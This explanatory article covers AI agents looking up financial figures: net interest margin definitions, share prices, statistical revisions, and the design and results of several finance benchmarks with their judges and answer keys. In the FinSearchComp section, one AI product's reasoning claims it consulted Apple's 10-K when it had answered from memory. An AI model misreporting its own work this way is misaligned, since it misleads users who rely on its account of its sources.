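The article concludes that AI models need XBRL data, which is unsurprising because its author is a board member of XBRL International. But the experiment also shows a limit of the format, because the model had all the tags and still had to guess.

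### Four margins for one bank

Net interest margin is usually defined as a bank's net interest income (the interest it receives minus the interest it pays) divided by its average earning assets, as a yearly percentage. Earning assets are the loans and investments that bring in interest or dividends. The formula uses their average because the income builds up over the year while the assets rise and fall.

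An invented bank has net interest income of $3,200 million for the year and average earning assets of $100,000 million, so its net interest margin is 3.20%. Three other calculations give figures that someone might also call its net interest margin.

| Version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual definition | 3,200 ÷ 100,000 | 3.20% |
| Tax-equivalent | (3,200 + 40) ÷ 100,000 | 3.24% |
| On year-end earning assets | 3,200 ÷ 106,000 | 3.02% |
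| On average total assets | 3,200 ÷ 112,000 | 2.86% |

The tax-equivalent version adjusts for interest that is free of federal income tax, such as the interest on many bonds issued by US states and cities. These bonds pay less than taxable ones, so a bank that holds many of them looks less profitable before tax than it is. The bank therefore raises the tax-free interest to the taxable amount that would leave the same sum after tax. At a tax rate of 21%, it divides the tax-free interest by 0.79, so about 150 becomes 190, which adds the 40 in the table.

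Year-end assets give a lower margin here because the bank grew during the year, but they would give a higher one if it had shrunk. Total assets also include things that earn no interest, such as buildings and goodwill, so dividing by them instead of interest-earning assets always lowers the result.

A margin calculated from quarterly income also has to be annualized. Suppose the same bank has net interest income of 820 in one quarter and average earning assets of 101,000. Dividing the income by the assets gives 0.81%, the return for three months. Multiplying by four gives a yearly rate of about 3.25%.

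Some sources, including Visbanking (2026) on its bank pages, give ratios for the year to date without annualising them. A bank with a steady annualised net interest margin of 3.2% would then show about 0.8% in March and 1.6% in June. An agent that compared the two figures could report that the margin had doubled.

### Which definition is official?

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, uses the usual definition of net interest margin. The glossary in the FDIC's *Notes to Users* (2025) divides net interest income by average earning assets and does not adjust for tax-exempt income. The invented bank's margin would be 3.20% under this definition.

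Other official sources use different definitions. The FFIEC's *One Quarter Annualized Income Analysis* (2026), part of the guide to a standard performance report on US banks, divides tax-equivalent income by average earning assets in one ratio and by average total assets in another. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Highlights* defines net interest margin as net interest income divided by average assets, which makes the invented bank's margin 2.86%.

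An agent therefore can't decide which version of net interest margin to use by looking for an official source. If the question doesn't specify a version, the FDIC's is a sensible default because it needs no assumption about tax, but the agent should still check which version its source uses.

For the first quarter of 2026, Southside published a net interest margin of 2.91% and a tax-equivalent margin of 3.01%. The release's table of performance ratios includes only the tax-equivalent margin, and the plain one appears in the text. The chief executive, Keith Donahoe, said "our net interest margin increased three basis points to 3.01%", without mentioning tax. The plain margin rose four basis points, from 2.87%.

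An agent that answers "3.01%", the tax-equivalent margin, could cite both the table and the chief executive. The answer would be defensible, since Southside calls this measure the industry's preferred one, but it would be wrong for an analyst filling a column with margins that don't include the tax-equivalent adjustment.

### Two rows called total assets

Southside's release has two rows named total assets for the same quarter. The balance sheet shows $8,802.2 million at March 31, 2026. A later table shows $8,589.6 million, the average for the three months to March 31. The two figures differ by about 2.4%, and both appear under the same date.

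The balance-sheet figure gives the bank's size on a given day, while a ratio such as return on assets usually needs the average. The average depends on how it is calculated. The FDIC adds the amounts at the start and end of a period, plus any in between, and divides by the number of amounts. For Southside's quarter, the average of the opening and closing balances is $8,658.4 million, about $69 million more than the average in the release.

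FinLLM Leaderboard's *XBRL Analytics* shows how the choice of total assets figure can change a ratio. A search for Coca-Cola's 2023 return on assets found 10.97% on a website, but dividing net income by the average of opening and closing assets gave 11.25%. The website probably used closing assets alone, which gives 10.97%. That result is lower because Coca-Cola's total assets grew from $92,763 million to $97,703 million over the year.

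Many large companies also report assets by segment, such as a consumer division. Segment totals may not add up to the group's total, because some assets belong to head office and amounts that segments owe one another cancel out. XBRL marks a segment with the same kind of extra label it uses for a subsidiary, so software that ignores the label can present one division's assets as the whole company's. The SEC's company-facts service avoids this by including only values that apply to the entire filer. For a group such as JPMorgan Chase, an agent also has to check whether the total belongs to the holding company or its bank.

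Occasionally the wrong row does no harm. "Total liabilities and shareholders' equity" always equals total assets, so an agent that copies it by mistake still gives the right number.

### Daloopa's chatbot test

Daloopa tested chatbots in 2025, before FinRetrieval. *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* describes the test, which had 500 questions, each with a single number as its answer. Five chatbots used their ordinary search tools, and Claude also took the test with Daloopa's database. Answers had to match the expected figure exactly. The last two columns give the number of wrong answers in the two largest error classes.

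| Chatbot | Exact matches | Ambiguous interpretation | Rounding or format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 with Daloopa | 91.6% | 12 | 18 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5 Thinking) | 64.2% | 62 | 76 |
| Grok 4 | 57.2% | 85 | 80 |
| Perplexity Finance | 34.2% | 180 | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 73 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.8% | 351 | 47 |

Ambiguous interpretation accounted for about half of all errors. Gemini alone made 351 of the 763. Without Gemini, the share falls to about 37%, not far above rounding and format at 31%. ChatGPT made more rounding errors than interpretation errors, and Claude without the database most often failed by not answering.

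The name of the class is also misleading. Daloopa put an answer in it when the model's reading of the question did not fit Daloopa's labelling instructions, so some of these answers may have been reasonable. Others were probably wrong, because Daloopa had no class for invented figures or figures from the wrong row, and those errors had to go into one of the existing classes.

One question asked for the 2022 adjusted EBITDA of YDUQS, a Brazilian education company. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The expected answer was 1,458.7 million reais. Gemini answered 1,543.9 million and Perplexity 1,107 million. Daloopa classed both as ambiguous interpretation, although the question named the measure, the year and the currency. Claude without the database found unadjusted EBITDA of 1.33 billion reais but declined to give it as the answer because it was a different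 measure, and Daloopa counted this as a failure too.

As with FinRetrieval, Daloopa sells the database that won and drew the questions from its own data. It also scored answers against its own labels, so an agent with access to those labels was always likely to make fewer errors of interpretation. The results are good evidence that chatbots in 2025 often returned a different figure from the one Daloopa counted as correct, but much weaker evidence that ambiguous questions were the reason. All the models tested have since had stronger successors.

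### Recalculating a figure that was already right

An agent can also find the right figure and then change it, as one did in FinRetrieval when it spread the half-year value over calendar periods. Kim and Huang call this over-calculation. In Daloopa's chatbot test, chatbots similarly calculated a measure that the company had already reported. Neither study counts these errors separately.

Recalculating a reported net interest margin can make an answer worse, even when the calculation is careful. Southside reported a margin of 2.91% for a 90-day quarter. If an agent checks this by dividing net interest income of $57,689 thousand by average earning assets of $8,031,446 thousand and multiplying by four, as the FFIEC does, it gets 2.87%. Both inputs are correct, but Southside appears to annualise by days. Multiplying by 365/90 instead of four gives the reported 2.91%.

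The wrong result would be hard to diagnose because 2.87% is also the margin Southside reported for the previous quarter. A reviewer who found that figure in the release might think the agent had picked the wrong period.

Agents can also repeat an adjustment the source has already made. If a database stores the invented bank's tax-equivalent margin of 3.24% as "net interest margin", an agent that adds the tax adjustment again gets 3.28%.

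Some lookups require a calculation, as fourth-quarter revenue often does. An agent should first look for a published figure that fits the question, and calculate one only if it finds none. If it recalculates a published figure as a check and gets a different result, it should report the published figure and mention the difference.

### Asking the user or stating the definition

When a question has several reasonable readings, an agent can ask the user which one is meant, or choose one and state it in the answer. Neither of Daloopa's tests compared these approaches. Both allowed only one reply per question and counted a reply without a figure as a failure, so an agent that asked for clarification would have failed the question.

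Asking the user which definition to use prevents the error, but it interrupts them and doesn't work for an agent that runs unattended. It also assumes that the user knows the answer, and Fastabend could hardly have chosen among 80 revenue concepts. A question in ordinary words, such as whether to include a bank's interest expense, would be easier to answer than a list of tags.

An agent can state the definition in a few extra words. For Southside, it could answer, "2.91% for the first quarter of 2026, or 3.01% on a tax-equivalent basis," and an analyst could then take the right figure without asking again. But people copy numbers into spreadsheets without the words around them, so an agent that fills in a spreadsheet should put the definition in its own column. The agent also has to find out which definition its source uses, and say so if it can't tell.

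For a single lookup, it is usually better for the agent to state which definition it used, and to give both figures when the source does. Asking the user makes more sense before a long job, because one answer can settle the definition for every company in a table.

Mixing definitions is most harmful when comparing banks. First Merchants Corporation, another US bank holding company, reported a tax-equivalent margin of 3.29% for the fourth quarter of 2025, 31 basis points above Southside's 2.98%. An agent that instead used Southside's margin without the tax-equivalent adjustment, 2.87%, would report a gap of 42 basis points. That is about a third too large, even though the banks published both figures.

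## Market prices and official statistics

A company rarely changes its published total assets for a past date, but its share price changes every trading day. Statistical agencies revise many figures, such as monthly job numbers, after publication. For either kind of figure, an agent has to check when the number was current as well as what it measures.

### Which day and which price

The New York Stock Exchange closes at 4 p.m., which in summer is 4 a.m. the next day in Beijing. An analyst in Beijing who asks on a Monday for the latest US closing price therefore needs Friday's. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made up of questions whose answers keep changing. For Monday, September 14, 2026, its answer key used US prices from Friday, September 11.

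Some shares do not trade every day. The latest session for such a share is the last day it traded, but public web pages often show today's date with a volume of zero, and agents in the test copied that row. An old date doesn't always mean a figure is stale. The latest Chinese deposit rate in the test dated from January 15 and was still correct in September.

A stock also has several prices in a single trading day. On August 27, 2025, Walmart's shares opened at $95.90, closed at $96.08 and traded between $95.60 and $96.32. A forecasting website gave the "current price" that day as $96.02. Hu and colleagues published these figures from the search results of a chatbot, which correctly chose the closing price. Currencies trade around the clock and have no single closing price, so for exchange rates Hu and colleagues accept any answer within the day's range, plus a small margin.

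### Splits, dividends and share classes

Apple split each of its shares into four on August 31, 2020. The shares had closed at $499.23 on the previous trading day and opened at $127.58 after the split. The raw prices show a fall of 74%, but a quarter of $499.23 is $124.81, so shareholders gained about 2%. Most price charts now divide the older prices by four, and an agent that takes one price from such a chart and the other from an old news story will calculate a meaningless price change.

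Many data services adjust for dividends too. Suppose a share closes at $100 just before it loses the right to a $2 dividend. A common method multiplies all earlier prices by 0.98, which turns an old price of $50 into $49. Each later dividend lowers it again, so the adjusted price for the same past date keeps changing. Other services hold the earliest price fixed and raise the later ones. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that agents gave wrong prices for Hong Kong shares because the agents used a website with a different adjustment method.

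Stock indices raise the same problem. A price index leaves dividends out, while a total return index assumes that investors reinvest them. The S&P 500 rose 12.68% in April 2020 as a price index and 12.82% with dividends. Hu and colleagues accept answers within 0.1 percentage points of 12.68%, so 12.82% would be marked wrong. The standard version of Germany's DAX includes dividends, so comparing it with the ordinary S&P 500 overstates how well German shares did relative to American ones.

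A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, but some companies have more than one class of share. Suppose a company has 8 billion shares in Shanghai worth 10 yuan each and 2 billion in Hong Kong worth 7 yuan each. Valuing each class at its own price gives 94 billion yuan, while applying the Shanghai price to all the shares gives 100 billion. An agent that reads a London company's share price as pounds when it is in pence gets a market value 100 times too large. Data services often mark pence as "GBp" and pounds as "GBP", codes that differ only in the case of the last letter.

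### How FinSearchComp works

Hu and colleagues at ByteDance Seed (the AI research arm of TikTok's parent company) and Columbia Business School created FinSearchComp, the test that includes the Starbucks question. They presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It has 635 questions of three types. The times below are the researchers' estimates of how long an analyst needs.

| Task | Questions | Example | Analyst's time |
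|---|---|---|---|
| Live data | 244 | IBM's latest closing price | 1–2 minutes |
| Simple historical lookup | 219 | Starbucks' total assets on September 27, 2020 | 5–10 minutes |
| Complex historical investigation | 172 | The S&P 500's best month from 2010 to April 2025 | 15–60 minutes |

Seventy finance experts built the test: 50 worked on the questions and 20 senior reviewers settled disagreements. One or two other experts solved each question without seeing the answer. For live data, a program fetches the correct value after the market closes, and a language model compares it with the agent's answer, checking only the number and not any date the agent gives.

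The test has 337 questions on global markets and 298 on Greater China. Another 50 experts used search tools to answer questions and provide a human baseline.

### Results from August 2025

Hu and colleagues tested 21 systems between August 1 and 20, 2025. Twelve were web products and nine were models reached through a programming interface (API). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the human experts and six of the web products.

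| System | Global, live | Global, simple | Global, complex | China, live | China, simple | China, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100.0 | 73.3 | 51.4 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 76.7 |
| Grok 4 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 51.2 | 64.9 | 67.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 76.9 | 67.2 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 44.5 | 27.4 | 51.9 | 46.0 | 12.5 |
| DouBao | 61.2 | 33.6 | 22.6 | 88.3 | 63.0 | 11.4 |
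| Kimi K2 | 30.6 | 47.1 | 10.7 | 35.1 | 73.0 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 56.8 | 51.0 | 13.6 |

(A chart in the paper gives the experts 81.1 on simple Chinese lookups, but only 88.1 fits their reported average.)

Grok 4 averaged 68.9% on the global questions, and the experts averaged 75.0%. Most of that gap came from questions about live prices, since Grok 4 almost matched the experts on complex questions. On the Chinese questions, the best system, ByteDance's DouBao, averaged 54.2%, compared with 88.3% for the experts.

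The experts missed more than a quarter of the simple global lookups, so a score of 68% on this task is closer to professional performance than it looks. Either the lookups are hard even for professionals with search tools, or some of the expected answers are open to dispute.

### What search and financial data added

Hu and colleagues compared four models with and without search. Search added an average of 40.8 points on live data, 29.0 on simple lookups and 8.1 on complex questions. A gain on live data is expected, because a model without search has no access to today's price. On historical questions, models without search sometimes produced the right figure from memory. For three of the four models, the comparison was between a bare API and a consumer product, so other differences between the two may explain part of the gain.

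A financial plugin, which gives a model direct access to market and company data, seemed to help further with live prices. On live data, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.3% on DeepSeek's own website and 69.2% in Tencent's YuanBao app, which had such a plugin. YuanBao led by only 5.1 points on simple lookups and had no lead on complex questions, which suggests that the plugin's price data made much of the difference on live data. But the two products' search engines and instructions may also differ, so a proper test would compare the same product with the plugin on and off.

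More reasoning didn't reliably help with live data. DouBao's "thinking" version scored 26.5 points lower than the ordinary one, while YuanBao's reasoning model scored 2.2 points higher. Hu and colleagues suspect that some models overthink easy questions.

### Where the agents went wrong

Hu and colleagues describe several recurring failures but do not count them:

- Agents used outdated pages or gave a figure the wrong date.
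- They took the wrong field from a valid source.
- They combined figures in different units or currencies.
- They had a suitable tool and did not call it, or chose an ordinary web search over a financial plugin.

When asked how much cash Apple used in investing activities in fiscal 2021, one product answered $144,266 million from memory, without running a search. Apple's 10-K shows $14,545 million, about a tenth of that. The product's reasoning mentioned "consulting" the 10-K, which it had not opened.

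Agents also overcomplicated simple questions, for example by calculating a market value in several steps instead of looking it up. Wang, Zhao and colleagues similarly found that agents estimated the value of a day's trading in US shares by multiplying volume by closing price. For Walmart on August 27, 2025, this gives $1,241.9 million instead of the reported $1,241.1 million. The figures differ slightly because the shares traded at many prices during the day.

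### Why scores differed between global and Chinese markets

US products generally did better on global questions and Chinese products on Chinese ones, especially for live data. Grok 4 scored 87.3% on global live data and 64.9% on Chinese live data, while DouBao scored 61.2% and 88.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that training data, language and search tools all contribute to this difference.

Search tools probably matter a great deal for live prices, which no model can learn in training. A model's country of origin does not always predict which market it handles better. The Chinese model Qwen3 scored 60.2% on global live data but only 18.1% on Chinese live data. On simple historical lookups, the strongest US products do almost equally well on both markets. Grok 4, for example, scored 68.1% on global questions and 67.0% on Chinese ones.

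The two sets of questions may also differ in difficulty. The experts did better on the Chinese historical questions, while Grok 4 and GPT-5 Thinking did much worse on the complex ones.

### Scores from 2026

Newer models have scored higher on FinSearchComp. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 73.8% for GPT-5.2, 70.2% for ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro, 66.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 52.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. *Financial Search and Analysis on FinSearchComp T2/T3*, a page on the benchmark aggregator Wizwand, lists the same scores under March 2026, along with 73.9% for MiroThinker-H1. The page's title indicates that these scores cover only the two historical tasks. GPT-5 Thinking answered about 50% of the questions in those tasks correctly in August 2025, so GPT-5.2 scored more than 20 points higher if its score includes both regions. All of these models now have stronger successors.

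The best recent evidence on live data is an October 2026 paper by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, which tested six models with a web search and a page reader. Scores ranged from 70.9% (Kimi K3) to 76.7% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash), with Claude Opus 5 at 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 74.5%. The questions were in Chinese, and the answer key came from a professional data service that the agents could not use. The researchers had dropped question types that every model solved in a trial, so current models probably do better on ordinary price questions. Several of the researchers work at StepFun, which made one of the six models.

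The team also measured how quickly answers go out of date. Over three days in September 2026, 76 of 109 answers changed at least once. Repeating the previous day's answer would have been wrong for 66 questions on the second day and 68 on the third. An agent that answered a question correctly one day could also get it wrong on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 57 out of 85 on both September 14 and September 16, but it went from right to wrong on 11 questions and from wrong to right on another 11.

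### First releases and revisions

Agencies often publish a first estimate before they have all the data. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported that employers added 147,000 jobs in June 2025. A month later it lowered the figure to 14,000, and in September it reported a loss of 13,000. An agent that relies on a news story from July will give an official figure that the bureau has since revised from a gain to a loss.

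As with restated company accounts, the right version depends on the question. An analyst studying how markets reacted in July needs the 147,000 figure, while one measuring the job market needs the latest revision. The St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* (2026) page links to ALFRED, the bank's archive of economic data as they stood on past dates. An agent can use it to retrieve the figure that was current on a given day. Hu and colleagues' FinSearchComp mostly avoids the problem by accepting a range of values for some revised statistics and stating a reference date for others, so its scores are weak evidence of whether agents choose the right version.

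Some official figures are published both with and without seasonal adjustment, which removes changes that recur every year so that one month can be compared with the next. Unadjusted US payrolls usually fall by more than two million in January as holiday work ends, but the adjusted figure often shows a gain. For consumer prices, the headline monthly change is adjusted but the yearly change is not. Agencies also recalculate the adjustments each year, so an adjusted figure can change even when the unadjusted figure does not.

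The US reports quarterly economic growth at an annual rate and the euro area does not, so growth of 1% in a quarter appears as about 4.1% in US figures and 1% in euro area figures.

### An industry's margin is not a bank's

An agent asked for one bank's net interest margin may find the figure for the whole industry instead. The FDIC (2026) reported on August 25 that the industry's margin was 3.32% in the second quarter, based on 4,238 banks and savings institutions. Flagstar Bank (2026) reported a margin of 2.17% for the third quarter, up four basis points, which implies 2.13% for the second. An agent that gave 3.32% for Flagstar's second quarter would overstate the bank's margin by more than half, but the figure would not look suspicious because it is an ordinary margin for a US bank.

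An agent can also confuse one aggregate with another. The FDIC's *First Quarter 2026 Quarterly Banking Profile* charts separate margins for five groups of banks sorted by asset size, and the Wisconsin Bankers Association's *Q2 2026 FDIC numbers confirm strength in Wisconsin banks* (2026) gives a figure for one state. The industry's margin also changes from quarter to quarter, as the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile* for the end of 2025 shows.

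| Banks covered | Quarter | Net interest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | Q4 2025 | 3.39% |
| Whole industry | Q1 2026 | 3.31% |
| Wisconsin banks | Q1 2026 | 3.58% |
| Whole industry | Q2 2026 | 3.32% |
| Wisconsin banks | Q2 2026 | 3.68% |
| Flagstar Bank | Q2 2026 | 2.13% |

The industry's margin may also differ from a typical bank's. The FDIC calculates it from the combined totals of all the banks, so the largest ones influence it most.

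An agent can report the wrong figure if it reads the wrong column of a table. Each row of one FDIC table gives twelve values, covering all banks and groups of banks. In the third quarter of 2024, return on assets was 1.09% for all banks but ranged from 0.65% to 2.86% among the groups.

An agent that asks for the "latest" figure from both a bank and a regulator may compare different quarters, because the two publish on different schedules. Flagstar published its third-quarter margin on October 23, about three weeks after the quarter ended, while the FDIC took eight weeks to publish the industry's second-quarter margin. The agent should choose the quarter first and then request both margins for it.

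## How accuracy is measured, and how far the scores can be trusted

A benchmark turns hundreds of replies into one percentage. To do this, its makers need an answer key, which lists the answers they treat as correct, and a rule for deciding whether a reply matches it. Two graders with the same key can mark the same reply differently.

### Grading a single answer

Agents reply in sentences, so most recent tests use a model judge, a language model that compares each reply with the answer key. Kim and Huang used GPT-5.2 as the judge and published its full instructions. The judge was given the question, the expected answer and the agent's reply. It first had to find the figure in the reply that matched the question's period and unit. It then turned brackets, or words such as "loss" and "outflow", into a minus sign, removed commas and converted units, so that 13.359 million matched 13,359 thousand.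 It then compared the two numbers and marked the reply right or wrong.

Under the instructions, the judge must follow the precision the question asks for, but there is no set tolerance for questions that don't specify a precision. The choice of tolerance can decide whether a reply is marked correct. Suppose a question asks for State Street's total assets at the end of 2025, and the answer key gives the group's total of $366,047 million. The last reply in the table gives the total for State Street's main bank instead.

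| Reply | Difference from key | Exact match | Key rounded like the reply | Within 1% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $366,047 million | None | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| $366.0 billion | 0.01% | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| $370 billion | 1.1% | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| $360,681 million | 1.5% | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Exact matching marks $366.0 billion as wrong, though most analysts would accept it. A 5% tolerance accepts a figure for the wrong entity, and would also treat Southside's net interest margin of 2.91% and its tax-equivalent margin of 3.01% as the same number.

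Strict matching can lower a score substantially. In Daloopa's 2025 chatbot test, accepting the 76 ChatGPT replies that failed on rounding or format would have raised ChatGPT's score from 64.2% to 79.4%.

Sometimes the answer key is less precise than the agent's answer. One question in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* asks how much Netflix's share buybacks fell between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The answer key gave 79%, and the judge accepted an agent's answer of 78.72%. Vals AI had told agents to give two decimal places, so if the judge had required an exact match, every agent that followed this instruction would have failed.

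### What FinanceBench found in 2023

FinanceBench, from the startup Patronus AI, was an early test of whether language models could answer questions about company filings. One of its simpler questions asks for 3M's capital expenditure in 2018, which was $1,577 million. Confino (2023) reported the results for 150 questions in *A startup tested if ChatGPT and other AI chatbots could understand SEC*. Some counts below are calculated from the article's percentages.

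| Model | Material supplied | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Search across many filings | 29 | 104 | 17 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Search across many filings | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Whole filing | 118 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude 2 | Whole filing | 114 | 32 | 4 |

When Patronus supplied only the section containing the answer, OpenAI's model answered 128 questions correctly but still failed on 15%.

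Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model answers wrongly rather than declining to answer, so a useful test report counts wrong answers and refusals separately. In the search setup, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo were both 19% accurate, but 78% of the answers Llama 2 gave were wrong, compared with 41% for GPT-4-Turbo, which declined to answer most questions. With the whole filing, GPT-4-Turbo gave 26 wrong answers instead of 20, but these were only 18% of the answers it gave.

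FinanceBench scores from 2026 are hard to compare with those from 2023. Chi and colleagues measured 44.8% in 2026 with complete 10-Ks, far below the 79% that GPT-4-Turbo scored with whole filings in 2023. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap probably comes from the particular model tested, the setup or a stricter standard for a right answer.

### Zero for one essential mistake

In May 2026, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, released *Finance Agent v2*, a harder version of its finance benchmark. It has 927 questions about public companies, and agents can use SEC and web search, a calculator and share prices. Three models judge the answers against several weighted checks. Some checks are "dealbreakers", facts or figures that a satisfactory answer needs, and an answer that fails one scores zero. Otherwise, it earns partial credit according to the checks it passes.

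Gemini 4 Argon led on October 29, 2026 with 65.40%. The best score depended heavily on the type of question.

| Type | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | Compare Rapid7's quarterly results with its earlier forecasts | 84.8% |
| General quantitative | Compare how long Home Depot and Lowe's hold their inventory | 81.8% |
| Adjustments | Reconcile Honeywell's operating income with its segment profit | 60.5% |
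| Comparables | Rank large US banks by their capital above the required minimum | 52.0% |
| Financial modelling | Judge whether Ralph Lauren could justify buying Capri | 34.5% |

Vals AI also measures how often an answer passes every check. Its page gives the best result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. The second is probably current, because it appears beside the leader's score of 65.40%.

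An agent that scores 65.40% may get fewer than a third of its lookups wrong, because even the general quantitative questions can require several figures and a calculation. Suppose an answer depends on ten figures and the agent finds each one correctly 96% of the time. If the errors are independent, it will have all ten right 66% of the time.

Version 2 also dropped the separate categories for simple retrieval (for example, finding Salesforce's revenue for one quarter), where models had done best. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on version 1.1 and 51.51% on version 2. FinRetrieval's 90.8% is a much better guide to accuracy on single lookups, although it applies to only one database.

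Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 69.5%. Vals AI lists results for several models on both versions, and their scores changed by very different amounts from one to the other.

| Model | Version 2 | Rank | Version 2.1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | 1 | 67.66% | 4 |
| Muse Spark Open | 61.34% | 3 | 60.66% | 28 |
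| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.59% | 11 | 67.85% | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 54.14% | 29 | 65.37% | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.48% | 35 | 65.43% | 12 |

Some models changed rank because new ones were added, but that doesn't explain why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 12 points while Muse Spark Open's score fell slightly. The settings may have changed for some models, since Muse Spark Open cost $0.77 per question on version 2 and $2.76 on version 2.1. A firm that chose a model by its rank on version 2 might have chosen a different one a few weeks later.

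### Marks for each step

*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades the steps as well as the final answer, because the final answer alone doesn't show whether an error was a small slip or a complete failure. Its 928 questions, written by 52 finance professionals, come with 15,656 yes-or-no criteria, each worth one to ten points.

In one question, the agent must calculate how much the annual recurring revenue of Udemy's business division would grow under stated assumptions. It has to find the current figure, $527.20 million, and the renewal rate for large customers, 97%. Multiplying them gives $511.38 million, and adding $25 million from new customers gives $536.38 million, which is growth of 1.74%. An agent that used the wrong renewal rate would still earn 6 points, for the starting figure, the new-customer figure and the two formulas. The nine scoring criteria add up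 to 30 points, though the paper gives the total as 32.

The researchers tested ten models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 tied for the best score on steps, at 58.8%, and GPT-5.5 got the most final answers right, at 44.3%. Models can rank differently on the two measures. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash by 8.7 points on final answers but was 2.3 points behind it on steps.

The step scores also suggest where the models go wrong. When they had found every input and chosen every definition correctly, nine of the ten models scored between 84.1% and 87.6% on the calculation. The models differed much more in how often they got that far. Finding the right figure therefore remains a large part of the difficulty, even in complex tasks.

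The overall scores, including the 44.3%, are low partly because of how Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues chose the questions. They worked at Rogo, a company with its own financial research agent, and included a question only if that agent and at least one other leading system had already got it wrong. Reviewers also rejected questions that merely combined many simple lookups.

### Questions across companies and years

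*Fin-RATE* compares 17 models on 7,500 questions about SEC filings. A third of the questions concern one passage, a third compare companies and a third follow one company over several years. In the main test, the researchers gave each model the relevant passages, so it did not have to search for them.

Average accuracy was 18.6 points lower on comparisons between companies than on single passages, and 14.35 points lower on questions covering several years. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures, but averaging its detailed results gives the order stated here.

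The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-5 with web search scored 43.0% on single passages, 43.6% on comparisons between companies and 43.5% on comparisons between years, so its accuracy did not fall. Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, fell from 57.5% on single passages to 3.3% on company comparisons. Human experts scored 92.4%, 82.7% and 85.9% on the three types.

GPT-5 scored 43.0%, but only 15% of its answers contained factual errors or contradictions. The judges labelled another 41% as partly correct, meaning that they left out important information but made no factual error. An answer to a lookup for one number can rarely be partly correct, which is another reason not to apply these scores to lookups. The 17 models tested are also well behind today's best.

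When models had to work from passages retrieved by a search, GPT-5's best score on a sample of single-passage questions was 26.2%. Missing evidence caused most of the decline.

### When the judge makes a mistake

Kim and Huang reviewed the 524 database replies that the judge had marked wrong, found that 13 were right, and corrected those verdicts. The judge's errors came mainly from ambiguous signs, inconsistent treatment of rounding and replies that gave a value in several formats.

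The paper's counts are slightly inconsistent. The published accuracy figures imply 534 wrong answers, and the paper's breakdown accounts for all of the 524 without the 13 corrections. The discrepancy is too small to change the main results, but it is unclear which totals include the corrections.

Kim and Huang did not check the roughly 3,476 replies that the judge had marked right, which is a larger gap. Reviewing only the rejected replies can raise a score but not lower it. If 2.5% of the accepted replies were wrong, the same error rate as among the rejected ones, the reported average accuracy would be about two points too high. There is no evidence that the two rates are equal, but such errors are plausible. The judge is given the expected figure and looks for a match, so it might accept a reply that lists figures for several years without choosing one.

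Checking a modest random sample of accepted replies would remove much of the doubt about their accuracy. If someone checked 300 and found no errors, the true error rate among accepted replies would very likely be below 1%.

The models that grade the answers are sometimes also being tested. GPT-5.2 graded its own replies in FinRetrieval. All three judges in *Fin-RATE* were versions of models in the test, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, had also written the questions. It scored only 20.2% on single passages, so writing the questions gave it no obvious advantage.

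Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues compared the marks given by two AI judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Their marks for final answers differed by less than 1.3 points for every model, but their marks for the steps differed more. Claude's marks for GPT-5.5 were 5.3 points higher than Gemini's, which was enough to move GPT-5.5 from third place to first. Claude's marks for its own work were only 1.9 points higher than Gemini's, so they do not seem to be biased in its own favour.

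These results suggest that model judges are fairly consistent when grading a single final figure. Consistent judges can still be wrong, because two judges can make the same mistake, and both will mark a correct reply wrong if the answer key is wrong.

### Errors in the answer key

Primer, the vendor that reported a perfect score on part of FinRetrieval, disputes some of the benchmark's expected answers. It describes three cases:

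- For Planet Labs, the key has a forecast of −$39 million. Primer found −$36 million in an SEC filing and thinks the question has the wrong period, because the company's fiscal year ends on January 31.
- For the building-supplies company Ferguson, the question expects pounds. According to Primer, the filing gives the tax adjustment in dollars.
- For the vehicle maker Winnebago, Primer's agent counted both towable vehicles and motorhomes in dealers' inventory, which gave 20,812 units. Primer considers the key's reading too narrow.

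Only the Planet Labs case is clearly a dispute about which number the company published. Companies usually give forecasts as a range and update them, so both figures could appear in Planet Labs' filings. The other two disputes are about currency and definition. Primer's post doesn't quote the questions or identify the filings, and each correction raises Primer's own score, so these cases are only weak evidence that the answer key is wrong.

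The Smith & Wesson question discussed earlier is a firmer example, because FinRetrieval's answer key matches the earnings release but not the audited 10-K. The benchmark would be better if it accepted both values or named the document in the question.

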